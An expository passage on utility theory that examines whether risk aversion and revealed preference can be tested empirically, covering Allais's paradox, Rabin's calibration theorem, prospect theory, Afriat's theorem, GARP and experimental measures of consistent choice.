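The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the point to the rule that rational people maximise expected utility. If von Neumann's construction defines utility, anyone who satisfies the axioms and chooses what she most prefers follows the rule automatically. Whether people satisfy the axioms is still an empirical question.

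### "Because her marginal utility diminishes"

A person is risk averse if she would rather have a gamble's average payout for certain than the gamble itself. An even chance of $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, so someone who would take any sure sum above $40 instead is risk averse. Economists often say that such a person avoids risk because her marginal utility diminishes.

Her preference for a sure $50 over an even chance of $0 or $100 means that *u*($50) is greater than ½*u*($0) + ½*u*($100). That inequality is an instance of concavity, so for someone who maximises expected utility, being averse to risk is equivalent to having a concave utility curve. If her choices among gambles also define the curve, then explaining her risk aversion by the curve's concavity only restates the aversion.

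Bernoulli thought that a further coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and he used this to explain their attitudes to gambles. On his view, the value of money exists apart from gambles, so the explanation could be false. Someone might get less satisfaction from each further dollar and still gamble because she enjoys the suspense, or get the same satisfaction from every dollar and refuse bets because she can't stand waiting for the result. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis more broadly, to cover an individual who "possesses (or acts as if possessing)" a utility function. The function may explain her choices if she possesses it, but it only describes them if she merely acts as if she does.

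In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), Daniel Ellsberg warned against confusing two notions of utility. Jevons and Marshall had thought of utility as satisfaction, which a person could judge by introspection, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles. Each method might yield a cardinal scale, but the scales need not agree.

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe two related mistakes in a list of common fallacies. One is to say that a person prefers a gamble because it has the higher utility, when the theorist assigned it the higher utility because the person prefers it. The other is to read differences in utility as strengths of preference. In the example, the steps from nothing to $40 and from $40 to $100 each add 0.5 to utility, but it doesn't follow that the two improvements would please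 the person equally. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reports that economists mostly came to agree that utility measured from gambles was cardinal in the mathematical sense but wasn't the older measure of how good things are for people.

The curve arguably still explains something, because it predicts choices about gambles other than those used to draw it. Suppose she is offered a 30% chance of $100 and otherwise $17. The gamble pays $41.90 on average, but its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, which is lower than the utility of a sure $40, so she should prefer the $40. If she does, a prediction that could have failed has succeeded, and the curve connects her refusal of the gamble to three earlier answers. But that connection is a pattern in her choices, and we can't learn from it what in her produces the pattern.

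Purchases can also refute the theory. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) sets out a condition, stricter than GARP, that purchases meet if and only if expected utility with a concave curve can rationalise them. Suppose someone has $10 to spend before the roll of a die. A ticket that pays $1 on a one or a two costs 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 on any other number costs 70 cents. Ten of each would give her $10 whatever happens. If she instead buys three of the cheaper tickets and thirteen of the more expensive ones, she takes a risk and gets only $9.67 on average. No increasing concave curve fits this choice, even though it satisfies GARP, as any single purchase does.

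### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that no utility curve fits, whatever its shape. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, which makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose D over C, since an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and D's prize is five times as large.

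If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then *u*(100) is greater than 0.1*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100) + 0.01*u*(0). Subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides shows that 0.11*u*(100) is greater than 0.1*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0). If she also prefers D to C, subtracting 0.89*u*(0) gives the opposite inequality, so no utility function fits both preferences. Together they violate the independence axiom. In the table, A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so under independence those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

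Some defenders of the theory say that such people are mistaken and should change one of their choices. That may be right about rationality, but it doesn't help an economist predict what these people will do. Expected utility, applied to sums of money, is therefore an empirical hypothesis that can fail, even though its users define the utilities by choices.

### Rabin's small bets

Allais needed enormous prizes and unusual odds, but Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, used coin tosses for a few dollars. He assumed that a person has one concave utility function for her total wealth and that, however rich she is, she turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11.

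If her wealth is *W*, her refusal of the bet means that the 11 dollars above *W* are together worth no more to her than the 10 dollars below it. On average, then, a dollar above *W* is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar below it. Because marginal utility never rises with wealth, the dollar at *W* + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at *W* − 10. The same reasoning applies at every level of wealth, so each additional $21 reduces the value of a further dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. After she gains $900, a further dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was at the start.

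If a dollar at her present wealth is worth one unit of utility, the first $21 she could win is worth at most 21 units, the next $21 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so no prize can be worth more than 231 units. With every $21 she loses, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth, so losing $168, or eight such steps, lowers her utility by at least 240 units. She will therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers that loss to $100. Similarly, someone who always refuses to risk $100 for an equal chance of winning $110 will refuse to risk $1,000 for an equal chance of winning a billion.

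Many people would refuse the small bets, but hardly anyone would refuse the large ones. It doesn't help much to suppose that a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer refuses small bets only up to some level of wealth. If she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then at $340,000 she must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

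The theorem also limits the defence that utility is whatever the gambles reveal. No concave utility function for wealth fits the choices of a person who always refuses the small bets and accepts the large ones, so diminishing marginal utility of wealth can't even redescribe them. Rabin accepts that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's dislike of very large financial risks. For modest bets he favours an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain.

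Rabin also found the problem in the methods of experimental economists. Someone may prefer a bet that pays $5 if event A happens to one that pays $10 if event B happens. This shows that she thinks A is at least twice as likely as B only if $10 is worth at least twice as much to her as $5. To avoid assuming this, experimenters offer chances of a fixed prize, since under expected utility a 10% chance of $100 is worth exactly twice as much as a 5% chance. But Rabin argues that if expected utility is true, people are almost indifferent to risk at such small stakes, so the precaution is unnecessary. If they do avoid risk at these stakes, expected utility is false, and the precaution is unjustified because it relies on expected utility.

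Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not that of income. The axioms don't specify what counts as a prize. If the prizes are gains and losses, the utility curve can bend sharply at zero however much the person owns, so refusing to risk $10 doesn't imply absurd choices about large bets.

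This reply keeps the axioms but gives up much of the original explanation, because it no longer depends on a dollar meaning less to someone who has more dollars. A person who goes from $1,000 to $1,100 has gained $100, and one who goes from $1,200 to $1,100 has lost $100. In the income version, these outcomes can have different utilities even though both people end up with $1,100, which is very close to what Rabin proposed.

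Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that don't assume expected utility, so abandoning that assumption isn't enough by itself to avoid the problem.

### Curvature or probability weighting

Under expected utility, a concave curve is the only possible source of risk aversion. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, adds another. People may give a probability more or less weight than its size warrants. If a gamble pays *x* with probability *p* and otherwise a smaller gain *y*, its value is

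*w*(*p*)·*u*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*p*))·*u*(*y*)

where *w*(*p*) is the weight the person gives to *p*. Expected utility is the special case in which *w*(*p*) always equals *p*.

The person who is indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has a concave utility curve under expected utility, with *u*($40) at 0.5. But if she gives an even chance a weight of only 0.4, then *u*($40) is 0.4, which is on a straight line. Her caution would then come entirely from how she treats probabilities, and her marginal utility for money could be constant. If the weight were 0.45, her caution would come partly from how she treats probabilities and partly from the curvature of her utility. Her answer is the same in every case, so the curvature an economist infers from it depends on the theory he assumes.

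More gambles can separate the curve from the weights. Abdellaoui and colleagues used a method that gives equal steps in utility whatever the weights are. They interviewed 47 economics students in France about hypothetical sums in French francs, at about six to the dollar. A student compared two gambles. One offered a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other offered a one-third chance of a larger sum *t* and otherwise only 1,000. The experimenters found the *t* that made her indifferent, at which

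*w*(⅓)·[*u*(*t*) − *u*(5,000)] = (1 − *w*(⅓))·[*u*(2,000) − *u*(1,000)]

They then replaced the 5,000 with her *t*, looked for a still larger sum, and repeated this until they had six steps. Every step adds the same utility because the right-hand side never changes. The fixed difference between 1,000 and 2,000 francs serves the same purpose as the second piece of cheese did in measuring utility for bread.

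The researchers then used the curve to check the weights. They asked 34 of the students what certain sum would be as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the sixth amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. If 5,000 francs has a utility of zero and the sixth amount has a utility of one, expected utility gives that answer a utility of 0.67. But in the step method, the amount with a utility of 0.67 was 18,023 francs on average. Earlier studies had found that people typically give a two-thirds chance a weight of about 0.51. With that weight, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51, which is close to the step method's result that 14,244 francs has a utility of 0.5. A one-third chance needs no such correction because people usually give it a weight of about one-third, and the students' answers to a similar question with that chance agreed with the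 step method.

The students' answers are therefore evidence against expected utility and for a utility curve less concave than expected utility implied. Because the experimenters took the 0.51 from earlier work, they couldn't adjust it to suit their results. But this also meant treating all the students as if they weighed probabilities alike, and the analysis works only for group averages. Tests on individual students gave no significant results.

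### Measures that don't use gambles

To find out whether diminishing marginal utility explains any risk aversion, one needs a measure of it that doesn't come from gambles. Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked the students to judge strength of preference directly. Each student took the first step, from 5,000 francs to her own first amount, and named a further sum that would be an equally large improvement over that amount. She went on in the same way up to the sixth step. These were the average sums in francs:

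| Step | From gambles | From direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

On both measures, later steps generally take more francs, so both curves are mostly concave. The experimenters found no statistically significant difference between the curves and concluded that choices under risk and introspection reveal the same one. But the students' answers varied so much, with a standard deviation of over 14,000 francs at the sixth step, that a test on 47 students could easily miss a real difference of 3,000 francs. The direct judgements are also higher at every step after the first, which is the same for both measures by design.

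The measures may also be less independent than they look. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the gambles in the step method prompt people to compare strengths of preference, which would make agreement between the measures unsurprising. The sure-sum questions have a different format, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

If larger studies confirmed that the two measures agree, it would no longer be circular to say that someone avoids risk partly because her marginal utility diminishes. An economist could measure her marginal utility without asking about gambles, then use it to predict her choices between gambles, and the prediction could be wrong. The agreement wouldn't show that either measure tracks pleasure, or that strength of preference causes the choices. A habit of comparing sums of money by their ratio could produce both sets of answers. Disagreement wouldn't show that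 one of the measures was faulty either, since, as Ellsberg pointed out, they may measure different things.

In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used people's ratings of their happiness or satisfaction with life, rather than gambles or comparisons between sums. The ratings came from six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They estimated how ratings rise with household income, after allowing for differences in age, sex, education, marital status and employment. They assumed that marginal utility is proportional to *y*^(−ρ), where *y* is income. If ρ is 0, marginal utility is constant, and if ρ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

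The combined estimate of ρ was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. At that value, doubling a person's income reduces the utility of an extra dollar to about 42% of what it was. The separate surveys gave estimates between 1.19 and 1.34, whereas estimates from choices under risk range from 0 to 10 or higher. Rabin's theorem and probability weighting suggest an explanation for this wide range. If people refuse bets for reasons other than marginal utility, an economist who attributes all their caution to the utility curve will get a different curvature from each kind of bet.

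The happiness estimate depends on its own assumption, that equal steps on the rating scale are equal steps in utility. If people need a bigger improvement to move from 8 to 9 than from 5 to 6, the ratings will flatten at higher incomes even if utility doesn't. Layard and colleagues looked for this compression of the scale and found some. Ratings were less scattered around their predicted values near the top, as expected if the top were compressed. Correcting for this lowered ρ only to 1.24, mainly because income has a small effect on the ratings. In the German survey, quadrupling income raised them by about one point out of ten.

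However, the correction assumes that true utility fluctuates equally at every level, which nobody can check without already having a scale for utility. The agreement between surveys doesn't settle the matter either, because people in different countries may all use bounded scales in the same way.

If we nevertheless accept the estimate and assume that the same curve governs choices under risk, we can calculate how much risk aversion it would explain. Suppose a woman with a household income of $50,000 treats her winnings as extra income for the year. With ρ at 1.26, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $49.97 to her. If she would accept as little as $40 for it, diminishing marginal utility explains only about three cents of the $10 difference between that price and the gamble's expected value of $50. The same curve implies that she would pay about $5,200 to avoid an even chance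 of gaining or losing $20,000.

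## What a finite set of choices can refute, and what it leaves open

Additive utility and expected utility both restrict the form of a person's utility function, so her choices can contradict either. But the claim that she maximises some utility function of unspecified form is compatible with every possible record of choices. Economists therefore add an assumption, usually that people want more goods rather than fewer. Two purchases can then refute the claim, but thousands may not determine her utility function, or even how she ranks the bundles of goods she could buy.

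### A function that fits every purchase

A constant utility function fits any purchases, even those of a shopper who chooses at random. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, utility maximisation therefore has no testable implications without further assumptions about the function.

The usual additional assumption is that a bundle with more of one good and no less of any other has a higher utility. A weaker assumption, local non-satiation, is enough. It requires only that, for any bundle a person has, an arbitrarily small change could give her one she prefers. She may still dislike olives and want no more bread. A constant utility function satisfies neither assumption.

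Either assumption lets an observer infer something about preferences from prices. Suppose the consumer buys bundle A when bundle B costs less. If B were at least as good as A, she could have bought B, used the money left over to improve it slightly, and ended up with something better than A. So if she maximises utility, A is better than B. If B costs as much as A, no money is left over, and the observer can conclude only that A is at least as good. Economists say that A is revealed preferred to B if she bought A when B cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if B cost less.

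### Two purchases that no increasing function fits

Let (1, 2) stand for one loaf of bread and two pieces of cheese. An observer records two shopping trips:

| Price of bread | Price of cheese | She buys | She spends | The other trip's bundle costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €2 | (1, 2) | €5 | €4 |
| €2 | €1 | (2, 1) | €5 | €4 |

On each trip, she passes up the other bundle although it costs a euro less. On the first trip, she buys (1, 2) when she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining euro on another loaf, giving her (3, 1). Any utility function that fits this purchase gives (1, 2) at least as much utility as (3, 1). An increasing function also gives (3, 1) more utility than (2, 1), so it gives (1, 2) more than (2, 1). On the second trip, she buys (2, 1) when she could have had (1, 3), so by the same reasoning the function gives (2, 1) more utility than (1, 2). No increasing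 utility function can fit both purchases.

These purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. In consumer data, it states that if A is revealed preferred to B, then B is not strictly revealed preferred to A. GARP extends the prohibition to cycles of any length. The extension matters when there are more than two goods. Suppose someone buys one kilo of fruit on each of three days:

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | She buys |
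|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | €2 | €1 | €3 | apples |
| Day 2 | €3 | €2 | €1 | bananas |
| Day 3 | €1 | €3 | €2 | cherries |

She reveals a strict preference for apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples, which violates GARP. Her purchases still satisfy the weak axiom, because no two days contradict each other. On day 1, for instance, she couldn't afford a kilo of cherries, so that day's purchase doesn't reveal how she ranks apples and cherries. With only two goods, any purchases that satisfy the weak axiom also satisfy GARP.

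A violation of GARP isn't always evidence against utility maximisation. Suppose a shop sells only whole cakes and whole pies. A customer buys a cake when cakes cost €3 and pies €2, and a pie when the prices are reversed. She violates GARP, but she may like the two equally. Choosing the cheaper item would have saved her a euro, but a euro buys nothing in this shop, so she loses nothing by spending it. Dziewulski and colleagues give a similar example and report that the problem disappears if she could have spent the money on something divisible, even something the observer doesn't record. The bread and cheese purchases avoid the problem without this assumption, because the leftover euro buys exactly one loaf on the first trip and one piece of cheese on the second.

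### Afriat's inequalities

By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP always fits some increasing utility function, and the proof shows how to find one. Number the purchases, and look for two numbers for each purchase *t*: a utility *u*ₜ for the bundle, and a positive number λₜ for the utility of an extra euro on that occasion. They have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

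*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*)

If bundle *s* would have cost €2 more than she spent at *t*, it may be better than what she bought, but by at most 2λₜ, the utility of €2. If it would have cost €1 less, it must be worse by at least λₜ, the utility of €1. For the two bread and cheese purchases, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

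When the numbers exist, each purchase defines a function that starts at *u*ₜ and adds λₜ for every euro a bundle would have cost above what she spent, or subtracts λₜ for every euro below. A bundle's utility is the lowest value these functions give it. This utility function rationalises the purchases. Any bundle she could have afforded at *t* gets at most *u*ₜ from the function for *t*, so its utility is at most *u*ₜ. The bundle she bought has a utility of exactly *u*ₜ, because the inequalities prevent the other functions from giving it less. Finding suitable numbers is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

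### Two purchases that leave the ranking open

Now suppose she buys (3, 1) when bread costs €1 and cheese €2, and (1, 3) when bread costs €2 and cheese €1. She spends €5 each time, and each time the other bundle would have cost €7. Neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so the purchases satisfy GARP.

Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since 0 is less than 0 + 2. For *x* loaves and *y* pieces of cheese, the construction then gives

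*U*(*x*, *y*) = min(*x* + 2*y* − 5, 2*x* + *y* − 5)

which makes the two bundles equally good. But the inequalities allow either bundle to be better than the other by up to 2. If we give (3, 1) a utility of 1 and keep the other numbers, we get a function that ranks it higher, and we can favour (1, 3) in the same way. All three functions fit both purchases, but they imply different purchases when each good costs €1 and she has €4 to spend:

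| Function | Utility of (3, 1) | Utility of (1, 3) | Purchase with €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(*x* + 2*y* − 5, 2*x* + *y* − 5) | 0 | 0 | (2, 2) |
| min(*x* + 2*y* − 4, 2*x* + *y* − 5) | 1 | 0 | (2.5, 1.5) |
| min(*x* + 2*y* − 5, 2*x* + *y* − 4) | 0 | 1 | (1.5, 2.5) |

Functions such as *xy* and ln *x* + ln *y* rank bundles the same way and differ only in the size of the utility differences, so no choice between bundles can distinguish them. The three functions here rank bundles differently, and one more purchase would rule out at least two of them.

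The two purchases still limit what she can buy next. Suppose she spent the €4 on three and a half loaves and half a piece of cheese. She could have had (3, 1) for the same money, so the new bundle would be revealed preferred to (3, 1). But when she bought (3, 1) for €5, the new bundle would have cost only €4.50, so (3, 1) is strictly revealed preferred to it, and the new choice would violate GARP. If she satisfies GARP and spends all her money, she buys between one and three loaves. Reporting one of the fitted functions without this range would give a much more precise prediction than the purchases support.

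The purchases also determine some rankings that quantities alone do not. Two pieces of cheese and no bread would have cost €4 on the trip when she bought (3, 1), so every increasing function that fits her purchases ranks (3, 1) higher, even though that bundle contains less cheese.

### Concavity comes free

The functions in the last table are all concave because Afriat's construction takes the lowest of several straight-line functions, which is always concave. The construction works for any purchases that fit a locally non-satiated ranking, whatever its shape. A finite set of purchases at fixed prices per unit therefore cannot refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation.

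In *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (2016), Polisson and Renou trace this to the economist's freedom in choosing utility numbers. In their example, a consumer likes (4, 1) best, then (2, 2), then (2, 1), and she bought (2, 2) when each good cost €2. Suppose we give the three bundles utilities of 3, 1 and 0. The bundle (3, 1) is halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), so a concave function would give it a utility of at least 1.5. But she bought (2, 2) when (3, 1) cost the same €8, so the utility of (3, 1) can't be more than 1. No concave function can therefore have these utilities.

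The numbers ¾, ½ and 0 keep the same order, and with them the minimum for (3, 1) is only ⅜, which causes no conflict. Purchases establish only the order, so with finitely many bundles an economist can always choose numbers whose gaps shrink fast enough towards the top. If choices between gambles fix the gaps, the economist loses this freedom, which is why a purchase of tickets on a die could refute expected utility with a concave curve.

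Samuelson wrote in 1950 that points where indifference curves bulge away from the origin are "shrouded in eternal darkness", because choices in a competitive market cannot reveal them. Suppose the drinker who dislikes mixing beer and milk has utility *x*³ + *y*³ for *x* glasses of beer and *y* of milk. She always spends her whole budget on the cheaper drink, and so does someone with the concave utility *x* + *y*. When the prices are equal, every mixture that uses the whole budget is as good as beer alone under *x* + *y*, so that utility still fits if she buys only beer.

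Whether a utility function fits choices made at equal prices depends on what an economist requires of the function. According to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), theorists before Afriat required its best bundles to be exactly the ones a consumer would buy. Afriat required only that the purchased bundle be among the best.

The drinker's choices from other menus could rule out every increasing concave utility function without ruling out every increasing one. Suppose she takes four beers when she could have had three beers and three milks, and on another occasion takes four milks over the same mixture. If her utility function is concave, two of each is at least as good as the worse of four beers and four milks. If it is also increasing, three of each is better than two of each, so she can't rank both four beers and four milks at least as high as three of each. *Afriat’s Theorem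 for General Budgets* (2006) extended the theorem to shops where the price per unit can vary with the quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that under such prices, GARP still guarantees an increasing function but no longer a concave one.

Whether concavity is a hypothesis or merely a convenience therefore depends on the kind of data. Some conditions are even less testable. With infinitely many options, a ranking has a utility function only if it meets a condition called separability, which ensures that real numbers can label all its levels in order. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) shows that adding separability to any theory of preference stated in first-order logic never adds an observable consequence. It cites Itzhak Gilboa, who defends the condition as something one accepts in order to use a mathematical model.

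A finite set of choices can refute smoothness. Suppose someone buys the bundle (2, 2) both when bread costs half as much as cheese and when it costs twice as much. No smooth increasing utility function fits these purchases, because her marginal rate of substitution at that bundle would have to equal the price ratio each time, and it can't be both a half and two. The purchases still satisfy GARP, and the function min(*x*, *y*) fits them.

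### What more purchases would settle

Her purchases may settle how she ranks (3, 1) and (1, 3) even if she can never afford both options at the same time. Suppose she later buys two loaves and a piece and a half of cheese for €5.50, with bread at €2 and cheese at €1. She could have had (1, 3) for €5, so the new bundle is better than (1, 3). When she bought (3, 1), the new bundle would have cost the same €5, so (3, 1) is at least as good as the new bundle. By transitivity, (3, 1) is better than (1, 3).

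Building on work by Andreu Mas-Colell in 1977, Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021) proved in *Exact inference from finite market data* that, under certain conditions, if a consumer prefers one bundle to another, some finite number of purchases reveals it. The prices must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible combination. Her ranking must be continuous and increasing, and she must prefer mixtures of equally good bundles to the bundles themselves. The number of purchases needed depends on the pair, and after any given number there are still pairs whose ranking nobody can infer.

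The theorem also requires that indifference curves not be spaced too unevenly. Within any moderate range of quantities, the widest gap between two neighbouring curves can be at most some fixed multiple of the narrowest. An example by Lloyd Shapley shows that without this condition, two different rankings can lead to the same purchases at all prices. No finite set of purchases can confirm or refute the condition, so an economist who uses the theorem to recover a ranking from data has to assume it.

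Experimenters often offer pairs of options instead of budgets, which avoids Shapley's problem but creates another. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, consider someone who ranks the numbers from 0 to 1 by size. Suppose the numbers are spoonfuls of sugar. The experimenter offers her pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, and she always takes the larger. After a hundred choices, the smallest amount offered might be a hundredth of a spoonful. A continuous utility function can fit all her choices by increasing from a hundredth upward, but also rise steeply as the amount falls from a hundredth to zero, so that it ranks no sugar above a full spoonful. More choices can test smaller amounts, but any finite number of them leaves a range near zero where the function could still do this.

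Chambers and colleagues also show that, whatever the person's true ranking, the rankings an experimenter picks to fit the data may approach universal indifference, which a constant utility function represents, as the experiment grows. This can't happen if the experimenter considers only rankings that favour more over less. Under fairly general conditions, any such ranking that fits the growing data approaches the true one. That restriction is reasonable for money or food, but not for places at different schools, because families disagree about which school is better.

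Even if an economist recovers a person's ranking perfectly, his estimates of the utility function may not converge to one that represents it. He could divide the same function by two on the second day, by three on the third, and so on. Every function in the sequence represents the ranking exactly, but the sequence approaches zero everywhere, which would mean the person is indifferent among all the options. Fixing the function's zero point and unit prevents this failure. But Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) warn in *Recovering Utility* that a utility function can be unique, given a person's whole ranking, and still not be recoverable from finite data. They also prove that when people choose among uncertain sums of money and prefer more money to less, an experiment that recovers the ranking also recovers the utility function in many standard models, including expected utility.

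### When no function fits exactly

These results assume that the person never makes a mistake. Real purchases often violate GARP somewhere, so researchers measure how far they are from satisfying it. Afriat proposed measuring the share of the budget that a consumer wastes. In the first bread and cheese example, the consumer spent €5 when €4 would have bought a bundle she had revealed to be at least as good, so she wasted 20%. Houtman and Maks proposed counting how many purchases an economist must discard before the rest satisfy GARP, which here is one out of two.

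*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves that every such measure either changes abruptly when the data hardly change or gives a perfect score to some purchases that no increasing, continuous utility function fits. In the paper's example, a consumer buys the bundle (4, 4) of bread and cheese for €12 when the prices are €2 and €1, although (2, 5) would have cost only €9. When the prices are €1 and €2, she buys (2, 5) for €12, and (4, 4) would also have cost €12. These choices violate GARP. If she had bought slightly less bread on the first trip and spent the saving on cheese, that bundle would have cost slightly more than €12 at the second prices, and there would have been no violation.

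Afriat's measure gives the original purchases a perfect score, even though they violate GARP. The Houtman–Maks measure detects the violation, but a tiny change in quantity moves it from zero to one, and errors in recording quantities could easily be larger than that. Chen and colleagues found no principled way to decide which defect is worse.

The same example shows why there may be no best-fitting utility function. An arbitrarily small change to her purchases would let some function fit them perfectly. By Afriat's measure, a function's error on her actual purchases can therefore be as close to zero as one likes, but never zero, so whichever function an economist picks, another fits better. The economist can avoid this by considering only functions with a given formula and a few adjustable parameters, but the result then depends partly on the choice of formula.

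Chen and colleagues propose drawing conclusions about the ranking without choosing a single utility function. A bundle is robustly preferred to another if every function that meets some standard of fit ranks it at least as high. They used supermarket records from American households to estimate how much more of other drinks would make up for a 25% cut in soda. The results were broadly similar under three measures of fit, although some measures gave wider ranges than others. The method can leave two bundles unranked, as it should when functions that fit almost equally well rank them differently.

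### What she chose and what she might have chosen

For menus without prices, textbooks state the weak axiom in terms of all the options that a person might choose. If she might choose A from one menu that contains both A and B, then she might choose B from another menu that contains both only if she might also choose A from it. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking objects that no observation could refute this version. A violation would require showing that she would never choose A from the second menu, and even a thousand choices of B would not rule out her choosing A the next time.

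Samuelson's original rule concerned what people actually take, so it doesn't have this problem. But a shopper violates it if she takes one of two identical tins on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Amartya Sen pointed out that someone who is indifferent between them can do this without contradicting herself. The textbook version allows for indifference, but according to the article, this makes it unfalsifiable.

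*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) gives an example in which an observer cannot detect an inconsistency in someone's choices. A person choosing a holiday would never choose Brussels over Amsterdam, but might choose either option when deciding between Korea and one of those cities. No complete and transitive ranking fits, because if she is indifferent between Korea and each city, she must also be indifferent between the cities. But an observer sees only that she has always gone to Amsterdam rather than Brussels. He can suppose that she might have gone to Brussels, which would make her indifferent between all three places and remove the violation.

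The objection is correct about bare menus. It restates the problem of the constant function, because the assumption that she might have chosen anything from every menu implies that she is indifferent between all options.

One reply is statistical. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a method, studied by Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, that infers which options a person might choose from how often she chooses them, using a threshold that the economist sets. If she had at least a 5% chance of going to Brussels each time, independently of the other times, she would have at most about a 0.6% chance of going to Amsterdam a hundred times in a row. Scientists usually treat claims about chances, which no finite record strictly contradicts, in this way. But the threshold is partly a convention, and the method requires many choices from the same menu by someone whose tastes don't change.

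In consumer data, the observer needs neither a threshold nor repeated choices. The two violating purchases of bread and cheese are evidence that she might choose (1, 2) on one budget and (2, 1) on the other. No increasing function fits those choices, whatever else she might have chosen on those days. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain the difference by contrasting Afriat's theorem with one that Marcel Richter proved in 1966 for arbitrary menus. Richter assumed that the observer knows every option the person might choose. Afriat needed only one purchase from each budget because he assumed that people want more goods.

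The same assumption can make the weak axiom refutable on menus. Suppose she takes an apple when she could have had a banana and ten cents. If she always prefers having the ten cents to not having it, she strictly prefers the apple to the banana alone, even if she would have been just as willing to take the banana and ten cents. If she later takes a banana when an apple is also on the menu, the two choices refute the claim that she has a stable ranking in which having the ten cents is always better.

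This answer depends on the assumption that she wants the money. An experimenter can test that assumption by offering her a choice between an apple and the same apple with ten cents. If she takes the apple alone, the assumption is false. If she takes the apple with the ten cents, she may want the money or be indifferent to it.

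## What experiments on consistent choice have found

A consumer can violate GARP with just two purchases. Researchers have run experiments to look for violations among psychiatric patients, students, schoolchildren and opera-goers, and most found some. The strength of this evidence depends on how serious the violations are and how likely someone choosing at random would have been to commit them too.

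### The cost of a violation

Economists usually judge how serious a violation is by Afriat's measure of wasted money, which they report as an efficiency index. In the first bread and cheese example, the consumer bought (1, 2) for €5 when (2, 1) would have cost €4. Suppose on her next trip bread costs 70 cents and cheese 60 cents, and she buys (2, 1). She spends €2, and (1, 2) would have cost €1.90. Each trip shows a strict preference for the bundle she bought, so she has violated GARP.

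Suppose we count one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost less than 95% of what she spent. The first trip still reveals a preference, because €4 is 80% of €5. The second doesn't, because €1.90 is exactly 95% of €2, so the contradiction disappears. The index is the highest percentage at which no contradiction remains. Here it is 95%, so by this measure she wasted 5% of her money.

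The index breaks a cycle at its cheapest point. Crawford and De Rock describe an alternative from Echenique and colleagues, which adds up the money a trader could extract from her by exploiting the whole cycle. She would lose €1 on the first bundle and 10 cents on the second, or 16% of the €7 she spent. Neither percentage measures how much satisfaction she lost. We would need to know her real preferences to measure that, and the test is supposed to examine whether she has such preferences.

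### The odds of catching a random shopper

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed judging a test by how often a consumer who picks a random point on each budget line would fail it. Economists call this probability the test's power. In the original pair of budgets, the shopper has €5 to spend on each trip. Bread costs €1 and cheese €2 on the first trip, and the prices are reversed on the second. If both goods are divisible, a random shopper violates GARP only when each of her purchases would have cost less than €5 on the other trip.

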